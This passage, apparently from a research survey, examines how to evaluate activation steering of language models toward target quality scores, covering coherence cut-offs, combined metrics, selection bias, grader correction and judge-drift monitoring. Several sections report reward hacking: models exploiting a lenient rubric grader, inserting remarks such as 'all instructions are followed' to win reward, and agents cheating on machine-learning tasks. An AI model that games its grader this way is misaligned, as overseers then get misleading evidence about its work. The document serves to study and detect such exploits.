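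The cut-off of 30 is also lenient, since a score of 50 on this judge's scale already means rambling. The highest coherent strength is also the wrong choice for a target in the middle of a scale. To reach a verbosity of 2, a user would have to score verbosity at several strengths and choose the coherent strength whose responses score closest to 2.

Other studies choose the strength differently. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes trying 15 strengths and keeping the highest at which no more than 10% of responses are incoherent. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, replace the search with a formula:

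strength = τ / peak,

where peak is the most that one unit of steering can raise the raw score of any token, and τ is the same for every concept. With τ = 5, a concept with a peak of 0.5 gets a strength of 10, and one with a peak of 2 gets 2.5. This evens out how strongly different concepts push on the model's choice of words, but it doesn't check the resulting text. For that, Madsen and colleagues have a judge score the concept and the quality of the text in separate calls.

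### How the cut-off can change the winner

A method that loses coherence gradually as strength increases benefits from a lenient cut-off, because it can use a higher strength. *Steer Like the LLM* shows the effect of the cut-off by comparing methods at two levels of average coherence. For each method, the search finds one strength that gives coherence just above the required level and one that gives coherence just below it, then interpolates between their trait scores. If one strength gives a coherence of 84 and a trait score of 60, and the next gives 76 and 70, the interpolated trait score at a coherence of 80 is 65.

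The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating traits. All three steering methods add a fixed vector at one layer, but they obtain their vectors differently.

| How the method obtains the vector | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at the coherence of prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Training to reproduce the activations of a prompted model | 71.6 | 48.8 |
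| Training to make a prompted model's responses more likely | 69.5 | 51.8 |

The order reverses completely. Prompting scores 71.6 on the trait. The first method seems better than prompting if a coherence of 80 is acceptable, but it reaches less than half of prompting's score when its text has to be as coherent as prompting's. On the two Llama models in the same study, the three methods ranked in the same order at both coherence levels. The choice of cut-off therefore doesn't always affect which method scores highest, but checking whether it does requires comparing the methods at more than one cut-off.

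### Ways to combine the scores

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, avoid a cut-off by combining the scores. A judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The result is the harmonic mean,

H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is 0 if any of the three is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, a little below their ordinary average of 1.67. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their average is 1.33. For each of 500 concepts per test, they choose the strength with the best result on five instructions and report its score on five others, so a strength that did well by luck gets no credit for it. Five instructions are still few for choosing a strength.

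Steering vectors scored far below prompting in AxBench. On the larger of the two models, at one of the tested layers, prompting scored 1.075 and vectors computed as the difference between average activations scored 0.322. Vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into thousands of separate features, scored 0.191.

Later work has narrowed these gaps. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders come close to a common form of fine-tuning if labelled examples help select and name the features. The best method in *Steer Like the LLM*, which steers every layer and varies the strength from token to token, reached 1.120 on the larger model. It also beat prompting on the smaller one, by 0.871 to 0.731, but its answers there were noticeably less relevant. The harmonic mean doesn't show this loss because a higher concept score offset it.

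The order of averaging matters too. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) averages each score over all responses before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose a model steered towards German produces German gibberish in half its responses and good English answers in the other half. On scales from 0 to 1, language and relevance both average 0.5, so their harmonic mean is also 0.5. Taking the harmonic mean for each response and then averaging would give 0, which better reflects that no response was a usable answer in German.

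Their conciseness score shows another weakness of these combinations. It is 1 minus the ratio of the steered response's length to the unsteered response's length, so it keeps rising as the steered response shrinks. One of their examples of successful steering towards short German text answers a question about vaccination and herd immunity with a single ungrammatical line that never mentions herd immunity.

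A third rule sets a minimum for general ability. *One Token Can Be Enough* describes trying strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and choosing the one that gives the most control among those that keep at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a general test, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. If the unsteered model gets 50% of the questions right, the steered one must get at least 40%. This can catch a loss of knowledge that a coherence judge doesn't measure. But the test questions differ from those the user wants answered. The strengths are also ten times apart, so the chosen one may be far below the highest that would qualify.

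These rules can rank the same two methods differently. Suppose every response from method A scores 80 for the attribute and 50 for coherence, and every response from method B scores 60 and 90.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attribute score with coherence of at least 50 | 80 | 60 | A |
| Highest attribute score with coherence of at least 60 | excluded | 60 | B |
| Harmonic mean of the two scores | 61.5 | 72 | B |

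Under the first rule, B gains nothing from its better text, because both methods pass. The 80% rule doesn't use these coherence scores and could favour either method.

The scoring rule also changes the ranking in real results from SteerEval, the benchmark that *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* introduces. On Gemma-2-9B, a trained steering vector called RePS expressed broad sentiments more strongly than a prompt with three examples, with a concept score of 3.27 out of 4 against 2.97. But prompting had the higher harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency scores, at 3.35 against 3.21. If the methods had instead been ranked by concept score after a cut-off on the other two scores, RePS would have come first as long as both methods passed.

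All of these rules assume that more of the attribute is better, so they need to be adapted for a target score. For a verbosity target of 2, one option is to replace the verbosity score r with 4 − |r − 2|, which is highest when the response is on target. Checking for an exact hit on [4, 4, 4, 2, 2] is simpler, because it already requires the top score for coherence. This acts as a very strict coherence cut-off, but its reliability depends on how well the grader recognises damaged text.

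### Understeered, successful and oversteered

Fan and colleagues mapped what happens between too little and too much steering. They took 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, and steered with two kinds of vector at 45 and 18 strengths. GPT-5-nano gave each of the 1.42 million responses one of three labels:

- **Understeered:** the response doesn't contain the concept.
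- **Successful:** the response contains the concept and coherently answers the prompt.
- **Oversteered:** the response no longer coherently answers the prompt.

"Oversteered" is different from overshoot. A response with verbosity 4 overshoots a target of 2 even if it is clear, and under these labels it could count as a success. The definitions also overlap when a response is both broken and missing the concept.

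As the strength rises, fewer responses are understeered and more are oversteered, and the success rate first climbs and then drops. Fan and colleagues left out cases where the unsteered response already contained the concept, so these successes are due to steering. Success rates ranged from 11% to 23% across the six combinations of model and vector. These figures include strengths that were plainly too low or too high, so a well-chosen strength would do better.

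The useful range of strengths depends heavily on the model, the concept and how the vector was made, and less on the prompt. On two of the models, a vector from a trained classifier needed about 20 times the strength of one computed as a difference between average activations. On the third, the classifier's vector worked at strengths more than 20 times smaller than on the other two. Some concepts have a wide usable range, but with others a small increase in strength takes the output from showing no sign of the concept to broken text. A strength from one paper is therefore of little use for another model, and one that suits verbosity may be wrong for complexity.

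Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when they steered models towards a persona than when they steered away from it. If verbosity behaves the same way, going from 2 to 4 could damage the text more than going from 2 to 0. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that steering uniformly at high strengths also made a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, less coherent.

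To check the labels, three people annotated 600 randomly chosen responses, 100 for each combination of model and vector. GPT-5-nano's labels had a kappa of 0.83 with the human labels and 0.74 with those of GPT-5.5, a stronger model. This is high agreement, but the task is easier than scoring from 0 to 4. The sample also covers all strengths, so it contains many responses with no trace of the concept and many that are obviously broken. Agreement is probably lower near the boundaries between labels, where the labels determine which strength a search selects as best.

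Such a search takes a lot of computation because every attempt needs full responses and a judge. Fan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict the label from the first six tokens. It compares the model's internal states with and without steering on the same tokens. On concepts it had not seen in training, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives the three labels equal weight) was about 0.7 out of 1. This was accurate enough to find nearly the best strengths with a small fraction of the usual computation.

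### When more strength doesn't help

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* shows that increasing the strength after missing a target often fails for specific requests. SteerEval covers personality, sentiment and language features, each with eight concepts at three levels. The first level states what to express, such as enthusiasm. The second adds how to express it, for example with celebratory emphasis. The third requires particular wording, such as the word "hooray".

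GPT-4.1-mini scored concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 4. The table shows harmonic means averaged over the three subject areas and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference between average activations | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
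| RePS (trained vector) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Prompting works about equally well at all three levels. The steering vectors come fairly close to prompting at the first two, but for exact wording, the simple vector barely improves on no steering. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the lowest success rates for surface features such as emojis and capital letters. One likely reason is that a vector added at every token strengthens a general tendency throughout the text, whereas "hooray" has to appear at one suitable point.

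For broad requests, raising the strength first increases the concept score and then lowers relevance and fluency, so the harmonic mean peaks at a moderate strength. For more specific requests, the gains are smaller and less consistent. When the request specifies exact wording, the concept score often stays low even at strengths that make the text worse, and in those cases no strength produces the wording while keeping the text coherent. A better vector, a different layer or a prompt may still work. Kang and colleagues found that steering the language of a response failed at every strength at the last layer they tested but worked at earlier layers.

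A target verbosity of 2 specifies a precise amount, though it is less specific than a required word. SteerEval doesn't test whether a model hits a precise amount, since its concept score is highest when the concept comes through most clearly.

### Fluent but wrong

Many coherence judges have to ignore factual errors, so a high coherence score doesn't mean that a steered response is true. Correctness needs a separate measure.

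Oozeer and colleagues did so with three questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, an older version of the exam mentioned above. Llama 3.2 3B answered 57.3% of the 171 questions correctly without steering. Adding ordinary steering vectors for various tones reduced this to between 52.8% and 55.5%, while K-Steering left it at 57.3%. K-Steering also left a second model's accuracy unchanged. This is reassuring, but the questions are multiple-choice, and a model that still picks the right letter could make mistakes in a steered answer of several paragraphs.

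Steering can also harm knowledge more than reasoning. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering that helps models judge whether an argument is logically valid, regardless of whether they believe its content. At the best strengths, the text remained fluent, with hardly any rise in perplexity. But performance on factual tasks fell sharply as steering suppressed the content of the text, while performance on formal logic often held up better. Part of this loss occurs because the steering is meant to reduce the influence of content, so the loss may be smaller for an attribute such as verbosity.

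Steering only a few tokens can do less damage than steering the whole response. *One Token Can Be Enough* compares steering throughout a response with steering that begins at the last token of the prompt and stops after one or five tokens. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then wrote a complete refusal without further steering. Across four models and five tasks, these short interventions often kept most of the steering effect and preserved more accuracy on MMLU-Pro or a set of mathematics problems than steering throughout. These tasks don't show whether a short intervention can hold verbosity at a chosen level for a whole response.

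Steering can also degrade text in subtler ways than making it incoherent or false. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) reports 15 unintended changes identified by an LLM judge and a human annotator. Steered responses were more ambiguous, more contradictory and less formal, and they used less evidence and less technical vocabulary. Several of these changes overlap with the HelpSteer attributes. Contradictions should lower coherence, and simpler vocabulary should lower complexity, so steering for something unrelated could move a response away from [4, 4, 4, 2, 2]. Adding a second vector reversed the unintended change in 78% of cases and preserved the original steering in 93%, but the test covered only six of the changes and only the most extreme shifts.

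The target [4, 4, 4, 2, 2] includes a separate correctness score, which most steering studies lack. That score helps only if the grader detects errors, and in the earlier Airflow example it stayed the same even though a command had changed. Checking both the steered and the unsteered response against a reference answer would show which errors the steering introduced.

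## What changes when the same grader also trained or selected the outputs?

Zhang and colleagues used scores from the reward model ArmoRM both to train the network that steers the language model and to calculate the 8% hit rate for Pre-Control. They also chose the size of the steering steps by the success rate on a validation set. A hit therefore shows that ArmoRM scored a response [4, 4, 4, 2, 2], and a person might score it differently. The paper reports no human ratings of the steered responses and no scores from a second grader. Its only other measure of the text is Self-BLEU, which shows how similar the responses are to one another and doesn't measure how close they are to the target.

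One of the paper's examples shows how ArmoRM and a person could disagree. A user asks what a phrase about backup power in a data centre means. The unsteered response scores [4, 4, 4, 3, 3], and the target is [3, 3, 3, 2, 2]. The steered response is two clear sentences and hits the target exactly. But on the HelpSteer scale, a coherence of 4 means a response is clear throughout, so a person could reasonably give this one a 4 and count it as a miss.

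### Training, steering and selection

A grader can influence the outputs it later scores in three ways:

- **Training against the grader.** The grader's score is the reward, and training changes the model's weights to increase it. Over hundreds of updates, the model can learn any habit that earns undeserved points and then repeat it in every response.
- **Steering by the grader during generation.** The weights stay the same, but the grader influences each response as the model writes it. If Pre-Control's network predicts ArmoRM's scores badly, responses miss the target and the hit rate falls. If ArmoRM itself is wrong by human standards, the responses still count as hits.
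- **Picking the best of N samples.** The model doesn't change, but keeping only the response with the highest score or, for a target, the closest scores favours responses that the grader has misjudged in the desired direction.

Studies can combine steering with selection. Zhang and colleagues did this by giving the model several attempts at a target and counting the hits from all rounds together.

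### How selection inflates scores

Across all responses, a grader's random errors roughly cancel out. They don't cancel among the responses with the highest scores, because lucky errors helped to put those responses there. If the true scores and the errors both follow normal distributions, a response that the grader scores as r has an expected true score of

μ + ρ(r − μ),

where μ is the average true score and ρ is the share of the variance in the grader's scores that comes from real differences between responses.

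Suppose the true scores average 2.5 and half the variance in the grader's scores is noise. Responses that the grader scores 4 then have an expected true score of 2.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.25. If the grader's scores have a standard deviation of one point, only about 31% of these responses have a true score that rounds to 4.

The bias is smaller for targets near the average. If true verbosity averages 2 and the target is also 2, responses with a score of 2 have an expected true score of 2, though about 32% of them still have a true score more than half a point away from 2.

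Taking more samples makes the inflation worse. Suppose every response has a true score of 3 and the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring of 4 responses gets about 3.5 on average, and the highest-scoring of 16 gets about 3.9. In practice, responses differ in quality, so taking more samples also finds better ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which real performance first rises and then falls as the number of samples grows. A likely reason, given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that more samples make it easier to find a response that exploits the grader's errors.

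A fresh score can remove the inflation if the errors vary from one run to the next. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) start with three scores from the same judge for every response. They pick a winner using two of the scores and evaluate it with the third, then repeat this with each of the other scores held back and average the results. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's average score from that judge, provided the errors are independent.

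If the judge tends to repeat its errors, the inflation returns. Shah and Li simulated this with true scores between 0 and 1. They generated eight scores for each of four responses, used seven to choose the best response, and used the eighth to evaluate it. With independent errors, the evaluation was accurate. When the errors in any two scores for the same response had a correlation of 0.1, the evaluation was 0.06 too high on average. At correlations of 0.4 and 0.8, it was 0.18 and 0.31 too high.

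Scoring a text again with the same reward model, such as ArmoRM, adds nothing, because the model gives it practically the same score every time. Only a different grader or a person can reveal an error in that score.

### Scores that rise only with the training grader

The usual way to detect this problem is to compare scores from the grader used for optimisation with scores from a grader not used for it. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a growing gap between the two sets of scores shows that the model is exploiting quirks of the first grader.

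Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this gap for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained the model to answer medical and science questions, each with a checklist of criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a training grader marked as met. The training grader was either GPT-4o-mini, which is weak, or GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same responses but had no influence on training.

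With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

| | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| New credits the whole panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
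| New credits the whole panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score, best and final | 0.293 and 0.277 | 0.319 and 0.316 |
| Growth in length of medical responses | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Grader's agreement with medical experts | 76.3 | 80.2 |

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a separate medical test, but another model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward did not show this decline.

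The last row of the table shows each grader's agreement with experts, measured as macro-F1 (100 is perfect), on responses that the Qwen model had not written. GPT-4o-mini was about four points behind GPT-OSS-120B, but it wrongly gave credit roughly seven times as often across the training runs. A grader's agreement with experts on ordinary responses can therefore be a poor guide to how accurately it grades a model that is being trained on its scores.

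The grader gave credit wrongly in three ways, about equally often. It accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, credited something the response never stated, or accepted a response that covered the right topic but didn't make the specific claim. On the HelpSteer scale, such errors would inflate correctness scores, because a 4 requires that nothing necessary is missing.

A stronger grader did not solve the whole problem, because the checklists were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the checklist weight was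 for including something, and little was for penalising errors or padding.

A new judge with the same faulty rubric can repeat the original grader's mistake. A verbosity target of 2 offers some protection against padding, since a longer response should score further from the target, but only if the grader detects the extra length.

Other training projects have run into cruder exploits. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes models that added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to their responses, which misled the grader into giving high rewards. Training the grader raised its F1 agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. Adding two criteria that told the grader to look for such tricks then fully solved the problem in these experiments. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a reward model for human-like conversation did reasonably well when tested alone, but a model trained against it learned to sound natural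 while ignoring logical consistency.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a controlled testbed for studying such exploits. The testbed adds known biases to the grader, so researchers know in advance which undeserved gains to look for.

### When the gains carry over to other judges

Training against one judge can produce gains that also appear in other judges' scores. In Self-Evaluation Elicitation, the method for teaching models to predict their own scores, Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-5.4's scores for the five HelpSteer2 attributes. The reward combined high scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence with accurate predictions of all five scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had no role in training, then rescored the responses.

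The table shows quality before and after training. Quality is the average of the helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 (training judge) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.644 → 0.704 | 0.575 → 0.599 | 0.682 → 0.718 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.788 → 0.792 | 0.637 → 0.660 | 0.828 → 0.843 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 0.568 → 0.575 | 0.464 → 0.483 | 0.631 → 0.658 |
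| WildBench v2 | 0.560 → 0.567 | 0.465 → 0.488 | 0.633 → 0.649 |

Both held-out judges measured an improvement on every benchmark. On HelpSteer2, the source of the training prompts, the gains they measured were 40% and 60% of the gain GPT-5.4 measured, so part of GPT-5.4's gain may be specific to the training judge. On the other three benchmarks, the held-out judges measured larger gains than GPT-5.4 did, whereas exploiting the training judge would make their gains smaller.

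The model's predictions of its own scores also became more accurate under all three judges. On HelpSteer2, where 1 would be perfect, accuracy rose from 0.632 to 0.731 for GPT-5.4, from 0.585 to 0.670 for Claude and from 0.651 to 0.709 for Gemini. The quality gains carried over to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose HelpSteer2 quality rose by 0.214 when scored by GPT-5.4 and by 0.223 when scored by Gemini.

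These results may differ from those of Mahmoud and colleagues because GPT-5.4 is a much stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini. Training also lasted only 150 reinforcement learning steps, while the HealthBench score in the other study began to fall only after step 200. With longer training, the judges' scores might have diverged. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained each model once and collected no human ratings, so their study shows that the gains carry over between language models but not that people would see them.

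The study also measured improvement, which is easier to confirm than whether a model reached a target score. Claude rated the trained Qwen model's average HelpSteer2 quality at 0.599 and Gemini rated it at 0.718, which are 2.4 and 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 4. The judges agreed that the responses had improved, but they could easily disagree about which ones deserved a 3.

Selection can also produce real gains. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes a test in which 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench 2 tended to pick responses that did better on these benchmarks (correlation 0.87), so choosing a better grader leads to better selections. This doesn't show that the scores given to the selected responses were accurate.

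### Why separate judges can share errors

A held-out judge is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the training grader. Language models learn from similar text and often go through similar training, so they may fail on the same responses. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the judges carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

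*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Taking the middle verdict of several judges doesn't remove mistakes that most of them make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looks at 83 cases in which a separate grader, Jev, was confident but wrong according to the reference label. A jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. Some of the reference labels could be wrong, but either way the jury added almost no new information about Jev's errors.

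Graders trained on the same ratings may also agree because they learned the same annotators' habits. ArmoRM was trained on the first HelpSteer dataset, so this could happen with any other reward model trained on those ratings. A judge from a different model family that had no part in training or selection is a better choice.

### What a human-rated sample adds

People can catch errors that all the models share. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to decide whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of these, and their verdict matched the human label in 18. The match rate would probably be higher on ordinary cases, but comparing the judges with each other could not have revealed the five errors.

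People can also check the level of the scores. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), language models supplied both the training reward and the evaluation scores. The three authors therefore rated 150 responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness without seeing the judge's scores, the training step or which model had written each response. The judge ranked the responses about as well as a person did, with a rank correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.82 for a person. On a measure that also penalises differences in level, the judge scored 0.786 and a person 0.807, and the judge rated some types of response as less harmful than the authors did. They therefore rely on the judge to track changes during training, but not to measure absolute levels. Whether a steered model reaches its target score depends on the absolute level, so this check would not be enough to confirm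 that it had.

The sample needs to include responses produced after the training, steering or selection. The experts in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues rated responses by older GPT-4 models. Their ratings show that the panel is a competent grader, but not how often experts would reject the trained model's claims.

For Pre-Control, people could rate steered and unsteered responses in random order, without knowing the target or ArmoRM's scores. Suppose ArmoRM's average verbosity score falls from 3 to 2 after steering, but the average human rating falls only from 3 to 2.5. By the human ratings, steering would have reduced verbosity half as much as ArmoRM's scores indicate, and many responses that ArmoRM scored as reaching a target of 2 would have missed it.

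## How can human ratings correct a grader's errors?

If people rate a sample of the responses that the grader has scored, a user can compare the two sets of scores to see how the grader errs, then apply a correction to thousands of other responses. The user can correct either the scores or the hit rate calculated from them, but a correction that makes the scores more accurate can make the hit rate badly wrong.

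### Four ways to correct a score

Let j be the grader's score for a response and h the human rating. Four common corrections make different assumptions:

- **A constant shift** adds the average of h − j to every score. It assumes that the grader is equally strict or lenient across the whole scale.
- **A straight line** replaces j with α + βj, with α and β chosen to minimise the squared error. It lets the error grow or shrink along the scale, but only at a steady rate.
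- **Isotonic regression** fits the curve with the smallest squared error that never goes down. It assumes only that a higher score from the grader never means a lower human rating on average.
- **Quantile matching** replaces j with F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)). F_J(j) is the share of responses that the grader scores j or lower, and F_H⁻¹ finds the human score with the same share at or below it. This assumes that the grader ranks responses roughly as people do, and that new responses have the same mix of levels as the rated sample.

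Suppose a grader and a person score 100 responses for verbosity, with these results:

| | Human 1 | Human 2 | Human 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 2 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Grader 3 | 12 | 26 | 12 |
| Grader 4 | 3 | 12 | 10 |

The grader's scores average 3 and the person's average 2, so a constant shift subtracts 1, turning the grader's 2, 3 and 4 into 1, 2 and 3. Quantile matching gives the same result. The straight line and isotonic regression both turn the grader's scores into 1.72, 2.00 and 2.28, which are the average human ratings in the three rows.

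If the target is a verbosity of 2, the person counts 50 hits. The shift and quantile matching also produce 50 hits, but the person agrees with only 26 of them. After the straight line or isotonic regression, all 100 scores round to 2, so the hit rate is 100%, even though these two corrections have a smaller average error after rounding (0.50 points, compared with 0.60 for the shift and quantile matching). When a grader is noisy, minimising the error pulls every score towards the average, so if the average is also the target, the correction produces hits that the person would not count.

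### What corrections achieve in practice

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with isotonic regression in *Who Judges the Judge?*. They had ten language models judge summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, corrected each judge's scores separately on each dataset, and then combined the scores of the judges most likely to be reliable for each text. For some of the weaker judges, the correction gave every response the same score, so the rank correlation with human ratings could not be computed.

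For the combined jury, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.67 to 0.69 on whether answers stuck to their sources, but lowered it from 0.49 to 0.46 on whether summaries were complete. Both changes are about as large as the normal variation between the study's ten runs, each of which used a different 60/20/20 split into training, validation and test data. On one set of summaries, the correlation for one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 0.62 to 0.54 because the correction changed many of its 5s to 4s. Such a correction is meant to fix the level of the scores, but the study doesn't report whether that improved.

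Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) did measure the level in *Quantiles, Not Points*. They compared 17 corrections on about 62,600 scores from four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, and kept 30% of the data for testing. For HelpSteer2, one of their five datasets, they fitted a separate correction to each attribute. The table shows median results over all the datasets, in points on a five-level scale. The first row is calculated from the improvements they report.

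| Correction | Mean absolute error | Gap between the two distributions | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Straight line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

The third column shows how far the grader's scores would have to move, on average, to have the same distribution as the human ratings. All three corrections reduce the error on individual responses by a similar amount, but only quantile matching brings the distribution closer to the human one. This makes it the safest of the three for estimating what share of responses scored a 2. However, about 45% of the corrected scores differ from the human rating, so a correction can't reliably show which responses are hits.

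The corrections also left the median rank correlation with human ratings unchanged at 0.494. They can make a grader less lenient, but not better at telling responses apart.

A third study, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), shows this most clearly for verbosity. Li corrected the scores of a cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to match those of a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li fitted the corrections on 600 HelpSteer2 items and tested them on the next 600. The biases below are converted to the 0 to 4 scale, and the last column shows how much a straight-line correction reduced the root mean squared error.

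| Attribute | Cheap judge's average bias | Correlation with the stronger judge | Slope of the line | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.5 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 19% |
| Correctness | 0.0 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 6% |
| Coherence | −0.1 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 16% |
| Complexity | +0.6 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Verbosity | +0.9 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 49% |

After correction, the average bias was close to zero for every attribute. The error for verbosity fell by half, but a correlation of 0.23 means the cheap judge's scores explain only about 5% of the variation in the stronger judge's scores. The correction mostly replaces each verbosity score with a value near the average, so a user with a verbosity target of 2 would learn almost nothing about whether a particular response reached it.

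The reference scores here came from another model, a stronger judge, so the corrected scores may contain any bias that judge has. The weak result for verbosity may also be partly due to the prompt, which told both judges that 0 is the worst score and 4 the best. The judges may have applied this to verbosity differently.

### Has the model changed, or the judge?

A correction is only valid for the judge it was fitted on. When a company updates a judge it hosts online, the judge's scores can shift without notice. If the average verbosity score then rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the control method may have got worse, or the judge may now give higher scores to the same text.

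Li separates these cases with a set of anchors, responses with fixed human ratings. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals, and a program tracks the gap between its score and the human rating. A change in the steered model affects new responses but not the anchors, so if the gap moves, the judge must have changed.

After every anchor, the program checks whether the gap has moved by more than chance would explain. An ordinary significance test repeated this often would raise many false alarms. Li's test works like a series of bets that the gap has moved. The stake starts at 1 and, on average, doesn't grow while the judge stays the same. The program keeps ten stakes, one for each direction on each of the five HelpSteer attributes, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. A rolling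 significance test raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

A second test checks the scores of new responses for a drop in quality. If only this test raises an alarm, the program attributes the drop to the system. If the anchors also trigger an alarm, either earlier or within a set number of responses afterwards, the program attributes the drop to the judge, even if the system has changed too.

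Li tried this in simulated streams of 1,200 HelpSteer2 items, with a change after the first 300:

- **A new judge version.** Switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash raised average scores by at most 0.3 points out of 4. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five items, the program detected the change in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, it did so in only 4.
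- **A stricter prompt.** This lowered four of the five attributes by about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The program correctly blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs when it waited up to 300 items for the anchors.
- **A worse system with the same judge.** The program blamed the system in 41 of 60 runs, missed the change in 17 and wrongly blamed the judge in 2.

Someone who tests a control method only occasionally can simply rescore all the anchors before each test. This isn't necessary for a reward model such as ArmoRM if the user keeps a copy, because the copy doesn't change. Rescoring the anchors tracks only the average gap, so it could miss a change that made the judge stricter on some responses and more lenient on others.

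### Correcting a hit rate

A user who needs only the hit rate can skip the individual scores and correct the rate directly. Let t be the true hit rate according to people, s the share of true hits that the grader accepts, and f the share of misses that it wrongly accepts. The hit rate that the grader reports is then

p = s·t + f·(1 − t),

and solving for t gives

t = (p − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a grader accepts 80% of true hits and 10% of misses. If it reports a hit rate of 31%, the true rate is (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 30%. The two errors almost cancel because it wrongly rejects about as many outputs as it wrongly accepts.

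The grader's errors don't cancel when hits are rare. This grader would accept about 10% of responses even if all of them missed the target. If it accepts 8%, the formula gives a hit rate of (0.08 − 0.10) / 0.70 = −3%. A negative hit rate is impossible, so the result means the data can't be distinguished from a true rate of zero.

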